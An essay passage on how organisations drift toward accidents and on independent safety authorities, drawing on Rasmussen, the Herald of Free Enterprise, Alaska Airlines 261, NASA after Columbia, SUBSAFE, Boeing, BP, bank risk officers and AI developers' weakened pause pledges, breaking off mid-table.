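Perrow blamed Bhopal and Chernobyl mainly on management failures. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argued in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) that both disasters came from a "systematic migration of organisational behaviour toward accident". On his account, people under pressure to save money and effort keep adjusting how they work, and the adjustments gradually use up the margin of safety without anyone intending it.

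### Boundaries and pressures

Rasmussen pictures all the possible ways of doing a job as an area with three boundaries. An organization that crosses the first loses so much money that it fails. Staff who cross the second have more work than they can cope with. The third is the limit of safe operation, and people who cross it may lose control of a dangerous process.

Inside the area, workers have a lot of freedom, because whoever wrote their instructions couldn't foresee every local condition. Rasmussen notes that almost nobody follows rules to the letter, even in nuclear power plants, and that civil servants can stage a strike by doing so. Migration then happens in steps:

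1. Managers press for lower costs, which moves the work away from economic failure (the cost gradient).
2. Staff look for easier ways of working, which moves it away from overload (the effort gradient).
3. People try small variations as conditions change from day to day. Rasmussen compares these local experiments to the random movements of gas molecules.
4. They keep the variations that save time or money without causing trouble, and start the next experiment from there.
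5. Eventually a quite ordinary variation crosses the limit of safe operation. If nobody can reverse it, there may be an accident.

People learn the wrong lesson at step 4. In *Why we need new accident models*, Sidney Dekker points out that an early arrival is easy to measure and brings immediate benefits, but it is hard to measure how much safety the crew gave up to achieve it. If the aircraft lands safely, the decision seems to have been safe.

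The model assumes that cheaper and easier ways of working tend to be more dangerous. That is often true, but in Schein's example the hand-washing boxes made the safe way of working easier, so the effort gradient favored safety. Managers can sometimes change the direction of a pressure as well as its strength.

### Safeguards that wear away

Dangerous plants usually have several layers of protection, so that one mistake doesn't cause a disaster. Rasmussen thought this arrangement lets the layers decay. When someone breaches one, the others still hold and nothing visible happens, so nobody learns that the plant has become less safe.

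Suppose a plant has three independent safeguards, each of which fails in one emergency out of 100. All three fail together in one emergency out of a million. If two stop working and nobody notices, the third still prevents an accident in 99 emergencies out of 100. The risk is 10,000 times higher, but the staff have about a 60% chance of getting through the next 50 emergencies without an accident.

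The limit for one worker therefore depends on what other people have done. Skipping a check may be fairly harmless while the other two safeguards work but very dangerous once they don't, and the worker may have no way of knowing whether they still work. A company can find out by testing each safeguard separately and comparing its failure rate with the rate the designers assumed. This gives managers evidence of decay before an accident.

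### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987, the British ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge, in Belgium, with its bow doors open. The crewman who should have closed them was asleep in his cabin. Water flooded in and the ship capsized. The British government's summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, puts the death toll at 193. The formal investigation in 1987 had confirmed 188 of those deaths.

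Rasmussen's diagram includes many causes besides that crewman. A shipyard had added heavy equipment to the ferry, truck companies routinely sent excess loads, and the ferry carried too many passengers, all of which reduced its stability. Managers had transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, which had a different berth from Calais, so the docking procedure changed. They also put the crew under time pressure, and the crew developed unsafe habits.

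According to Rasmussen, the people behind these decisions were each trying to save money in their own part of the business. They worked in different departments and companies and decided at different times, so none of them could see how the decisions combined, though an investigator could easily work it out afterwards.

He also thought that if someone had prevented the immediate cause of such an accident, another cause would very likely have set it off later. One accident can't prove this claim, and it seems too strong for Zeebrugge. Mr Justice Sheen, who led the investigation, reported that captains had asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed, and that managers had refused. The lights would probably have prevented this accident, though they would not have made the ship more stable.

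The captains' request also weakens the claim that nobody could see the danger. They saw an important part of it but couldn't authorize the repair.

### Migration, violation and practical drift

Migration doesn't require anyone to break a rule. In January 2000, Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. A nut that moved along a large screw to tilt the aircraft's horizontal tail had worn out its thread. Mechanics had to grease the screw regularly to prevent this, and Dekker traces how the time between greasings grew:

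| Date | Flight hours between greasings |
|---|---|
| Mid-1960s (manufacturer's advice) | 300–350 |
| 1985 | 700 |
| 1987 | 1,000 |
| 1991 | 1,200 |
| 1994 | 1,600 |
| 1996 | About 2,550 |

The airline also measured the wear less often. The manufacturer advised a check every 3,600 flight hours, but the airline's interval rose from 2,500 hours to 5,000 in 1985 and to about 9,550 in 1996. Dekker says that each extension made sense to the people who decided on it, that the regulator agreed to the changes, and that nobody broke any rules.

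His own account makes the last point doubtful. The screw from the wreckage showed no sign that it had been adequately greased at the previous service, so it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. The airline also measured wear with a homemade tool that fell far short of the manufacturer's specifications. But even if the airline had followed the rules perfectly, it would have greased the screw only every 2,550 hours.

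Migration is movement toward the limit of safe operation, whether people break the rules, relax them or make choices that no rule covers. It differs from a deliberate violation, which is a knowing breach of a rule and may be a single act. After an accident, investigators can nearly always find someone who broke a rule, but Rasmussen warns that this person may only have been following established practice.

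Practical drift is Scott Snook's term for the gradual separation of everyday practice from written procedure. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Snook used it to explain how American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Different units had adapted the rules to their own work, but each assumed that the others still followed the original ones. An auditor could detect such drift by comparing what people do with the manual. At Alaska Airlines, the manual had become less strict, so an auditor would also have had to compare the manual with the manufacturer's original advice.

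### How long a margin lasts

Lasting pressure matters more than a single push. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an organization has a safety margin of M = 10 units and loses d = 0.2 units a week. It reaches the limit of safe operation in M/d = 50 weeks.

| Change at the start | Weeks until the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| One campaign that restores 2 units | 60 |
| Half the pressure | 100 |
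| One campaign and half the pressure | 120 |
| A 2-unit campaign every 10 weeks | Never, while the campaigns continue |

The first campaign restores margin that the organization has just lost, so its exact timing doesn't matter as long as it comes before the organization reaches the limit. A campaign adds to the margin once, whereas a more realistic timetable or a larger maintenance budget reduces the loss every week. If a lasting change like these restores c units a week, the time to reach the limit becomes M/(d − c), where M is the initial margin and d is the weekly loss without the change. The steady loss stops when c equals d.

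Real work also varies from week to week. If random weekly changes with a standard deviation of 0.5 units are added to the steady loss, the average time to reach the limit is still about 50 weeks, with a standard deviation of about 18 weeks. One organization could have an accident after 30 weeks, while another that is just as careless could go 70 weeks without one. Bad luck could push an organization over the limit even if its counter-pressure exactly balanced the steady loss.

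Rasmussen argues that campaigns for safety culture can push people back from the limit of safe operation, but only while the campaigns continue, because the pressures of the job never stop. This supports Hopkins's view that the effects of appeals alone don't last, and explains why a series of budget cuts, as at Texas City, could have a more lasting effect than repeated warnings.

But the model doesn't show that structure always works better than culture. A manager who asks about safety every week for ten years applies more lasting counter-pressure than a safety bonus that the next chief executive abolishes. Changing a bonus scheme also doesn't affect the effort gradient, since people would look for easier ways of working even if nobody paid them to cut costs.

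Rasmussen preferred to show people where the limit is and let them practice dealing with it, rather than simply recommend a larger margin, which people may use up. For example, if better brakes lead drivers to go faster, the benefit shrinks, and it may disappear if the car then gives less warning before it skids. He thought working close to a known limit could be safer than requiring a wide margin that erodes unpredictably. This approach requires someone to locate the limit. Engineers can often do so for a chemical plant, but Rasmussen admitted that it was still a research problem for less structured work.

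### Evidence and hindsight

Rasmussen's evidence for migration comes mostly from accidents, so we can learn little from it about organizations that cut the same corners and stayed safe. People who relax a precaution are sometimes right to do so. In *The Operations Gradient*, Brooker reports safety researcher Richard Cook's view that repeated success leads people to believe the safety margin is too conservative and that they could use some of it. If the original margin was only a cautious guess, using some of it may be sensible.

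Critics can say that drift is visible only in hindsight. Once an aircraft has crashed, a researcher can pick out the decisions that led to the crash and call them drift, even if people made similar decisions elsewhere without harm. Dekker largely accepts that insiders could not see drift as it happened. He argues that each small step away from yesterday's practice seems too minor to report, and that after enough steps, people treat what would once have counted as an incident as normal work.

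Some of the warning signs at Alaska Airlines were available before the thread failed. The manufacturer of the DC-9, the earlier aircraft with the same tail mechanism, received reports within about a year of the aircraft's first flights that the thread was wearing much faster than predicted. These reports were a reason to be careful about greasing it less often. In 1985, the interval for measuring wear also went past the manufacturer's recommended figure in a single step. Nobody was required to keep a record of the wear measurements, although one might have revealed the trend. With better records, the airline still could not have predicted exactly when the thread would fail, but it could have compared the risk with the savings.

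To test the model fairly, researchers would have to specify the limit and start measuring the margin before anyone knew the outcome. They could follow a group of plants for several years, recording overdue inspections, staffing and the failure rate of each safeguard. The model predicts that margins will shrink faster where pressure is greater and that the effect of a single safety campaign will fade. There would be strong evidence against it if plants under heavy pressure kept their margins without any counter-pressure, or if margins shrank just as fast where pressure was light. A single accident wouldn't confirm or refute the model, because the timing of accidents depends heavily on luck.

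Some studies test parts of the model. Caskey and Ozel found that injuries rise when companies only just meet profit forecasts. This finding and Cohn and Wardlaw's work on cash flow both fit the cost gradient, but neither study followed a safety margin as it wore away. Rasmussen cites studies of antilock brakes and separate bicycle paths in which people's adaptation offset some of the intended safety gain.

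Brooker, a software engineer, doubts that people always compensate for safety measures by taking more risks. Road safety has improved a great deal since researchers first claimed this, and skiers don't seem to take significantly more risks when they wear helmets. Compensation also differs from migration. A driver who speeds up until the road feels as risky as before settles at a preferred level of risk, while the organizations Rasmussen described keep moving toward the limit. The evidence for the pressures he described is therefore stronger than the evidence for the long, steady movement he thought they produce.

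### Testing time and safety pledges at AI developers

A frontier AI developer can limit the danger of a new model by testing it thoroughly and stopping if the tests show too much risk. Both take time that a competitor might use to get ahead. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers days to evaluate its latest models, compared with months for earlier ones. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

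Shorter testing could be an example of migration. If a developer cuts a week of tests and the model turns out to be harmless, the time saved is obvious and the lost protection is not, so the shorter schedule can become the starting point for the next model. But OpenAI's explanation could also be right, since automated tests may cover more in a day than people once covered in a week. The number of days isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. It would be better to compare what the old and new tests covered, and how many serious problems each missed that users later found.

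Developers have also weakened their promises to stop. The same month, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable. The company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

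The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some had made their pledges depend on competitors. Reviewers on the index's seven-expert panel called this a "moving goalpost". The institute is an advocacy organization and scores companies partly on whether they endorsed a public statement on superintelligence, so it isn't a neutral judge of how much these pledges were worth, but its finding that four companies changed them is easier to check.

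The argument for making a pledge conditional is that a pause by one developer achieves little if its rivals carry on, and may leave the least careful of them in front. The objection is reasonable, but the promise still became weaker when it looked hard to keep, which is an example of the pressure Rasmussen described.

Anthropic made its change openly, publishing a new version of its policy that anyone could compare with the old one. This is very different from a safeguard that decays without anyone noticing. There may also have been good reasons to revise pledges written before such capable models existed.

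But openness doesn't rule out migration. Alaska Airlines extended its maintenance intervals through official documents too. If a developer judges each new policy only against the one before, several modest, public revisions could take it far from its original promise. The developer could check for this by publishing, with every revision, a comparison with the first version and an estimate of how much risk each change adds.

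Conditional pledges can also weaken standards without anyone breaking a promise. If every developer promises only to be as careful as its rivals, the least careful one can set the standard for all of them. Standards would fall further only if someone undercut that level, but it may already be low, since the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. How far a pledge lets a developer lower its standards depends largely on which companies it counts as competitors.

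Some changes have gone in the other direction. The institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. We would expect this if regulation acted as a lasting counter-pressure, though a longer document isn't necessarily stricter. The institute complained that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, which makes it hard even for the developer's own staff to tell how close a model is to the limit.

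OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 followed incidents involving its own agents. Brooker notes that an accident pushes people away from the limit, but that effect weakens as the memory fades. If Rasmussen is right, precautions OpenAI added after the incidents will weaken under the pressure of later releases unless something besides memory keeps them in place.

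## Independent technical authority and reporting lines

The pressures Rasmussen described never stop, so a precaution lasts longer if someone has the permanent job of defending it. Some organizations give that job to an independent technical authority, a body that controls the technical safety requirements and doesn't depend on the managers responsible for cost and schedule. It also controls waivers, which are formal permission to go ahead with something that fails a requirement. Managers still decide what to build and when, but they need the authority's agreement to lower the standard.

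### Six tests of independence

An organization chart is a poor guide to independence. A safety director may report straight to the chief executive and still have no money, no data and no power to stop anything. It is more informative to ask:

1. Who writes the technical safety requirements, and can anyone else change them?
2. Who can grant a waiver?
3. Who sets the body's budget?
4. Who appoints, promotes and removes its staff?
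5. Can it get the information it wants and run its own tests?
6. Can it stop the work, and has it ever done so?

Neither an advisory safety team nor an auditor can hold up a launch. The manager can ignore the team's recommendation to delay, and the auditor, who may have a secure budget and full access to records, arrives after the decision. Both are still useful. For example, an auditor may find hundreds of old waivers that nobody has looked at for years.

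If nobody has used their authority to stop work for years, it may be because nothing dangerous came up or because nobody dares to use it. NASA officials told the Columbia accident investigators that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". But the investigators found that the safety staff for Columbia's last flight had hardly spoken.

We can ask the same questions about a bank's risk department or the safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic.

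### How the shuttle program paid for its own oversight

During the launch of the space shuttle Columbia in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

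NASA's field centers employed the safety staff, but the shuttle program paid for their services and decided how much oversight it could afford. The staff therefore depended for their jobs on the program they were supposed to criticize. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center represented the center, the shuttle program and NASA headquarters at different points in the safety process. Before each launch, he organized a safety review for headquarters that covered work he had advised the program on.

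The shuttle program also controlled technical requirements and waivers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and its crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, or 77%, and had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years. NASA granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a critical part, and no spacecraft can have a backup for every part, so the large number of waivers doesn't prove neglect. The unreviewed waivers are more worrying, because nobody was checking whether the original reasons still held.

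Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. When a large piece came off during a launch in October 2002, they approved the next flight anyway. The manager who chaired the mission management team during Columbia's flight looked up the reasoning behind that approval and called it "lousy" in an email. A body with the power to decide what counted as an anomaly could have stopped flights after the October launch, before Columbia flew.

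Engineers who suspected damage during Columbia's flight asked for photographs of the shuttle in orbit, and managers refused. The engineers then had to prove there was a danger without the pictures that might have shown it. The Board thought NASA had the burden of proof the wrong way round, which matters most when evidence is missing. A lack of photographs is a reason to carry on if managers assume the shuttle is safe until someone proves otherwise, but a reason to take some if they assume it is unsafe.

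The pressure to keep to the schedule was obvious. Dulac and colleagues mention that NASA gave all shuttle employees a screensaver counting down to the launch of a new section of the International Space Station.

### Repeated advice to separate safety from the program

Outsiders had been telling NASA for years to make its safety staff more independent. After the loss of Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created an office at headquarters but didn't give its head that authority, and the field staff still relied on the programs for money. Congress's auditors criticized this funding arrangement in 1990, and a team appointed by NASA said in 1999 that the safety organization was not independent enough.

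NASA's history before 2003 is a poor test of whether culture follows structure. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes culture as a force that can persist through reorganizations, which counts against the idea, but NASA's reorganizations left the most important part of the structure, the funding, much as it was. Ted Baker's hospitals are a poor test too, because a serious version of the structural remedy was never tried there either.

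The Board recommended changing the organization because it thought new policies and procedures would help only a little, and it didn't want to ground the shuttle permanently. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Board, said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Graham Warwick of FlightGlobal reported that the Board had "no confidence" that the shuttle could fly safely for more than a few years on "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone.

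The Board wanted an independent authority that alone could grant waivers. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The Board also recommended giving the safety office at headquarters its own funding and direct authority over the shuttle's whole safety organization.

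### NASA's warrant holders

NASA made its chief engineer the technical authority, and he delegated that authority to experienced engineers called technical warrant holders. Some were responsible for a system, such as the shuttle's propulsion, and others for a discipline across the agency. They could not report to a program manager, and headquarters paid for their work from a shared pool.

| Test | Shuttle safety staff before 2003 | The Board's proposal | Warrant holders |
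|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Program controls them | Authority controls them | Warrant holders control them |
| Waivers | Program controls them | Only the authority can grant them | Warrant holders approve them |
| Budget | Mostly from the program | Directly from headquarters | Shared pool at headquarters |
| Choice of staff | Centers and programs | Not specified | Chief engineer |
| Information | Program usually knows more | Authority does its own analysis | Partly from engineers who also work for the program |
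| Stopping a launch | Possible in theory | Authority verifies readiness | Disputes go to headquarters |

This was close to what the Board had asked for, but stopping a launch still depended on headquarters. A warrant holder had the same standing as a program manager on questions of human safety, and if they disagreed, either could take the dispute to more senior managers. Somebody has to settle such disputes, but a technical authority can be overruled without anyone else finding out. The disputed requirement would still be in the manual, and outsiders would assume the shuttle met it. NASA could guard against this by requiring any official who overrules a warrant holder to send a signed statement of the reasons to an outside safety panel.

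NASA also opened a separate engineering and safety center, which investigated problems on request. *Safety assessments released on four NASA projects* (2004), from Government Executive, reports that the center had a budget of $45 million and handled 49 requests in its first six months, including at least two from anonymous informants. Its head claimed the authority to stop a flight. The center was well funded and well informed, but it didn't control the requirements or the waivers, so it was closer to an adviser than a technical authority.

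### A simulation of the new authority

NASA asked a group at MIT to help decide how to measure whether its independent technical authority was working. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) listed 250 ways it could fail, of four general kinds: the authority could approve something dangerous, forbid something safe, take too long to decide, or make a good decision that had no effect. An authority that is slow or too cautious eventually becomes dangerous too, because people stop supporting it.

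The group then built a computer model of the shuttle program, linking launch pressure, safety staffing, complacency and the authority's credibility. They ran it 200 times, varying their assumptions about the authority by up to 30% in either direction. In more than 75% of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time. Its work still got slowly worse, because years of success made safety look like a solved problem and managers moved resources elsewhere.

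In the remaining runs, the authority's influence rose quickly and then collapsed because it lacked staff, money or support. Accidents followed, and managers responded by spending more on safety, but the authority had already lost too much credibility for this to help. Its overworked staff began granting many waivers to keep the shuttle flying.

The 75% figure depends on the range of assumptions and on equations that the group based on accident reports, NASA's own plan and their experience of the agency, so it is not a forecast. The program they were studying partly funded the research, though their conclusions don't appear to flatter it. The explanation for the two outcomes is more useful than the percentage. An influential body attracts good engineers, who increase its influence. This process can also run in reverse, so small initial differences can lead to very different results.

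Dulac and colleagues suggested watching whether the best engineers still applied to join the technical authority. In the simulation, the number of waivers became informative only once risk was already rising fast. The number of problems awaiting investigation gave an earlier warning, although a low number could also mean that nobody was reporting problems.

They also found a weakness in the design. Warrant holders had their own budget, but they got much of their information from "trusted agents", engineers who also worked on the shuttle and were exposed to its deadlines. NASA could have used only full-time outsiders, but they would have known less about the shuttle. The old safety staff had also lacked knowledge. When they argued in meetings, the program's engineers nearly always had more data and better analysis, which is one reason the safety staff tended to accept what they heard.

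### NASA changes the design

Michael Griffin became administrator in 2005, and NASA replaced the warrant holders after about a year. It moved technical authority into the ordinary engineering departments of its field centers and dropped "independent" from the name. Engineers there would certify that the requirements were good enough for a safe flight, the program manager would certify that the shuttle met them, and the safety staff would check that the manager was right. The engineers answered to the director of their center, who was outside the program's chain of command.

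A reasonable argument for the new design was that it gave authority to people who did the technical work every day. But a center director runs the place where much of a program's work happens, and has reasons to want the program to go well. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2005) warned that an authority that relied on center directors for its independence might not be what the Board intended. The design would work only if the directors kept strictly to their institutional role.

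NASA declined to give the shuttle's safety staff separate funding or a direct reporting line to headquarters. The NASA Office of Inspector General didn't insist, and instead asked the head of safety to show that oversight was independent in practice. NASA agreed and expanded its audits. The inspector general noted in the same document that the centers' chief financial officers now reported to the chief financial officer at headquarters instead of to center directors. So NASA was able to move a reporting line out of the centers when it wanted tighter control of its accounts.

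It is hard to say whether the changes made the shuttle safer. Foam came off the tank again in July 2005, on the first flight after the accident. A month later, *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management* (Harwood, 2005) reported that seven of the 26 members of an outside review group had complained of "persistent cultural symptoms" and blamed poor leadership. But the other 19 members did not sign the complaint, and the warrant system was still very new.

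The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without losing another crew. Two of its first 113 flights had ended in the loss of the crew, so without any improvement it would have had about a 68% chance of completing 22 more safely. NASA also redesigned part of the tank and began to inspect the shuttle for damage in orbit, so the new reporting lines were not the only possible cause of any improvement.

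In February 2026, NASA announced that its outside safety panel had named technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges, along with budgets and the workforce. According to Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026), the panel thought it important to keep that authority strong and independent as NASA relies more on private companies.

### Submarines, reactors and rockets

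The Board's main model was the US Navy. In April 1963, the submarine Thresher sank during a test dive, killing everyone on board. Two months later the Navy started SUBSAFE, a program to make sure submarines can keep water out and recover if they flood. The Navy limited how deep a submarine could go until it had passed a new certification.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, a SUBSAFE program manager who wants to relax a requirement needs two other bodies to agree. One has the final say on technical requirements, and the other checks that submarines comply with them. The Board found that SUBSAFE seldom granted waivers and was fairly well protected from budget pressure. By contrast, NASA's managers had to weigh safety against cost and schedule themselves.

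The Navy lost one more submarine, the Scorpion, in 1968. It had not completed its SUBSAFE certification, and nobody has established why it sank. No American submarine has sunk at sea since, a record long enough that luck is an unlikely explanation. But submarine design, welding and crew training also improved over those decades, and the loss of the Thresher led the Navy to make many changes at once.

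Culture may have contributed too. SUBSAFE teaches its staff about the Thresher and the Scorpion, much as air traffic controllers talk about Überlingen. The effect of these lessons is hard to separate from that of the rules. The structure probably helps the lessons continue, because a program with a protected budget doesn't have to cancel training when money is short.

The Navy's reactor program has the best statistics. By 2003 it had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. If accidents happened at a constant rate, we could be 95% confident that the rate was below about one in 1,800 reactor-years. The program's director serves for at least eight years, long enough to resist a manager who only needs to finish one ship. Headquarters staff regularly rotate into the field to stay in touch with the work they control. Contractors have to put technical recommendations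 in writing after other experts have reviewed them, which also makes it harder to overrule someone quietly.

In the program, the engineers who own the reactor's technical requirements are also responsible for its safety. This addresses another objection to independent safety bodies, that line managers may decide safety is now someone else's job. The Board stressed that the Navy had not simply handed safety to an outside oversight department.

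The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's third model was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit company that checks rockets for the US Air Force and sends a formal letter when one is ready to launch. It had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories. The Board gives a failure rate of 2.9% for launches with this verification and 14.6% for commercial launches. But the figures come from a briefing at an Aerospace Corporation forum, and commercial customers may have used different rockets or accepted more risk for a lower price.

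All three organizations were already known for their success when the Board chose them. To learn how much their structure contributed to that success, we would also need to look for organizations that had serious accidents despite having equally independent authorities.

### Boeing's engineers

Boeing changed its reporting lines after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. In both crashes, flight-control software acted on a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Most Boeing engineers had reported mainly to the leaders of aircraft programs, who were also responsible for cost and schedule. In September 2019, on the advice of a board committee, the company said engineers would report to its chief engineer instead. It also created a central organization for product safety.

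Some Boeing employees also check the company's designs on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration. They have formal authority, but Boeing pays them. Congress ordered an expert panel to examine this arrangement. In February 2024, the panel reported that Boeing's reorganization of these employees' unit had made it harder for managers to interfere with them or retaliate against them. It also found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions about pay and the order of furloughs.

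Boeing had done better on reporting lines than on control over people's careers. An engineer who reports to the right person may still keep quiet if someone else can affect her salary. The panel also found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety culture, more than four years after the reorganization. This is evidence that attitudes don't quickly follow a reorganization, though one could reply that the incentives had not changed enough.

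The panel studied Boeing's organization and culture, so its findings don't show whether the new reporting lines produced safer designs. The new lines also had limited relevance to the factory. In January 2024, a plug covering an unused exit blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. An independent chief engineer can insist on a sound design but can't ensure that the factory follows it, which requires an equally independent check on production.

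### Central control of risk at BP

BP before 2010 illustrates Hopkins's argument that companies should control risk centrally. Its plant managers were responsible for profit and loss, and the engineers who might have objected to a cost cut usually worked for the managers who wanted it. Under these conditions, a company can easily have a strict safety policy at headquarters but nobody on site with the power to apply it.

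After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, BP created a central function for safety and operational risk. Its experts worked in the business units but reported through a separate line to the head of the function. They could audit a site and intervene in its work. Placing them on site helped with a common complaint about central control, that people at headquarters know too little about local conditions. BP's line managers remained responsible for running their operations safely, so they could not leave safety to the new function.

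This closely fits Hopkins's recommendations, but BP's later record can't easily confirm them. The company changed many things after 2010, including its leaders, and regulators watched it much more closely. It also sold some of its most troublesome operations, including the Texas City refinery, which can reduce a company's accidents without making it more careful.

SafetyAtWorkBlog reports that Hopkins compares companies' organization charts before and after disasters, and that he sees the new structures as a response to what chief executives and boards had learned about risk. This fits his view that structures reflect leaders' priorities, but it also means that a company may not adopt an independent authority until its leaders have been badly frightened.

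### Chief risk officers at banks

Disasters are too rare to provide good statistics on reporting lines. Banks provide better evidence because there are many of them, they publish a lot of information, and the 2007–2008 financial crisis tested them all at once. Many have a chief risk officer, who monitors how much the bank could lose and can object to dangerous business.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at large American banks. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive whose pay was high relative to the chief executive's, and if the board's risk committee was experienced and met often. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and performed better. They also had lower tail risk, the risk of very large losses,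 which the study measured by how far a bank's shares fell on their worst days.

The pattern extended beyond the crisis. Between 1995 and 2010, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk in the next. This makes it less likely that banks strengthened their controls only after becoming safer.

Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid studied reporting lines in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012). Banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board of directors had better share returns and return on equity during the crisis than banks whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive. Conventional signs of good governance, such as an independent board, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance.

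That last finding suggests a limit to the remedy. Reporting to the board protects a risk officer from an overconfident chief executive, but not from directors who want to take the same risks, and limited liability gives directors who serve shareholders a reason to take them. Both studies also rely heavily on outcomes for shareholders rather than for depositors or taxpayers.

The main difficulty is that banks choose their own structure. A cautious bank is more likely to appoint a powerful risk officer and also more likely to avoid dangerous loans. Suppose that there are 100 cautious banks, each with a 2% chance of failing in a crisis, and 100 bold ones, each with a 10% chance. If 80 of the cautious banks and 20 of the bold ones have a strong risk officer, the results would look like this on average:

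| | Cautious banks | Bold banks | Expected failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong risk officer | 80 | 20 | 3.6 | 3.6% |
| Weak or no risk officer | 20 | 80 | 8.4 | 8.4% |

A researcher who couldn't tell the two kinds of bank apart would conclude that a strong risk officer cuts the failure rate by more than half, even though the officers in this example have no effect. Researchers can adjust for a bank's size, debts and type of business, but caution is hard to measure. In this case, culture would cause both the lower failure rate and the reporting line.

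A risk officer's high pay is ambiguous for the same reason. It may give the officer influence, or the chief executive may already have listened to the officer and set the pay accordingly.

A regulator could provide better evidence by requiring only banks above a certain size to change whom their risk officers report to. Banks just above and just below the threshold should otherwise be similar, including in how cautious they are. If the banks just above it then took fewer dangerous risks than those just below, the new reporting line would be the most likely reason.

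## Whether culture has causal force of its own

A bank's cautious culture may lead it both to appoint a strong risk officer and to refuse dangerous loans. Culture would then have produced both the bank's structure and its safe behavior, which is the reverse of what Ted Baker and Hopkins claim. Testing their claim requires separating three things that culture might do.

### Three roles for culture

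Culture might only pass on the effect of structure. For example, if managers reward speed, crews get used to hurrying, and a newcomer hurries because everyone else does. The crew's habit does cause the newcomer to hurry, but it would die out if managers stopped rewarding speed.

Culture might also affect conduct while structure stays the same. Reason described something like this in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, where he wrote that an ideal safety culture keeps an organization working toward safety whatever its leaders' personalities or commercial worries. An example from Hopkins supports this view more than his own. A man who works carefully in a factory may ride with a motorcycle club in the evening and come as close to losing control as he can, because the members admire skill, and no bonus scheme or reporting line produces that admiration.

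Culture might determine which pattern of conduct people follow when their incentives allow several. British drivers keep left and French drivers keep right, although both have the same incentive to avoid a collision. Once everyone keeps left, nobody gains by switching alone.

Kreps (1990), in *Corporate culture and economic theory*, applied this idea to companies, and Itoh (2016) explains the argument in *A Retrospective*. An employment contract can't cover every situation, so the employer usually decides what to do in those it leaves out. Employees accept this as long as the employer has a reputation for fairness, but in a situation nobody foresaw, the two sides may disagree about what is fair. A principle they already share gives them an answer. Kreps called this principle, together with the means of communicating it, corporate culture. He thought it depended on the organization's history,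 so two companies with identical contracts could have different cultures.

Kets (2021), in *Organizational Design*, models how such expectations interact with a team bonus. Suppose two workers can each do careful safety checks all year or skip them. To each worker, the effort of checking is as bad as losing $1,000. The chance of a year without a leak is 100% if both check, 50% if only one does, and 25% if neither does. The company can't see who checks, so it pays each worker a bonus of b dollars if there is no leak.

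If his colleague checks, a worker gains by checking too when

b − 1,000 > b/2, or b > 2,000.

If his colleague skips the checks, he gains by checking only when

b/2 − 1,000 > b/4, or b > 4,000.

| Bonus | What the workers do |
|---|---|
| Below $2,000 | Neither checks |
| $2,000 to $4,000 | Both check or neither does, depending on what they expect of each other |
| Above $4,000 | Both check |

With a $3,000 bonus, a worker will check if he thinks there is at least a one in three chance that his colleague will. With a $2,500 bonus, he needs to think the chance is at least 60%. A company whose workers trust one another to be careful can therefore pay a smaller bonus. But Kets points out that stories about teamwork aren't enough on their own. In this example, no story would get anyone to check for less than $2,000.

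In the model, a strong culture can also be a disadvantage. A company has to pay more to change workers' conduct when all of them expect others to skip the checks than when only most of them expect this.

The three roles lead to different predictions:

| Role of culture | If only structure changes | If only culture changes | Two groups with the same structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on the effect of structure | Culture and conduct follow | Conduct soon goes back | Become alike |
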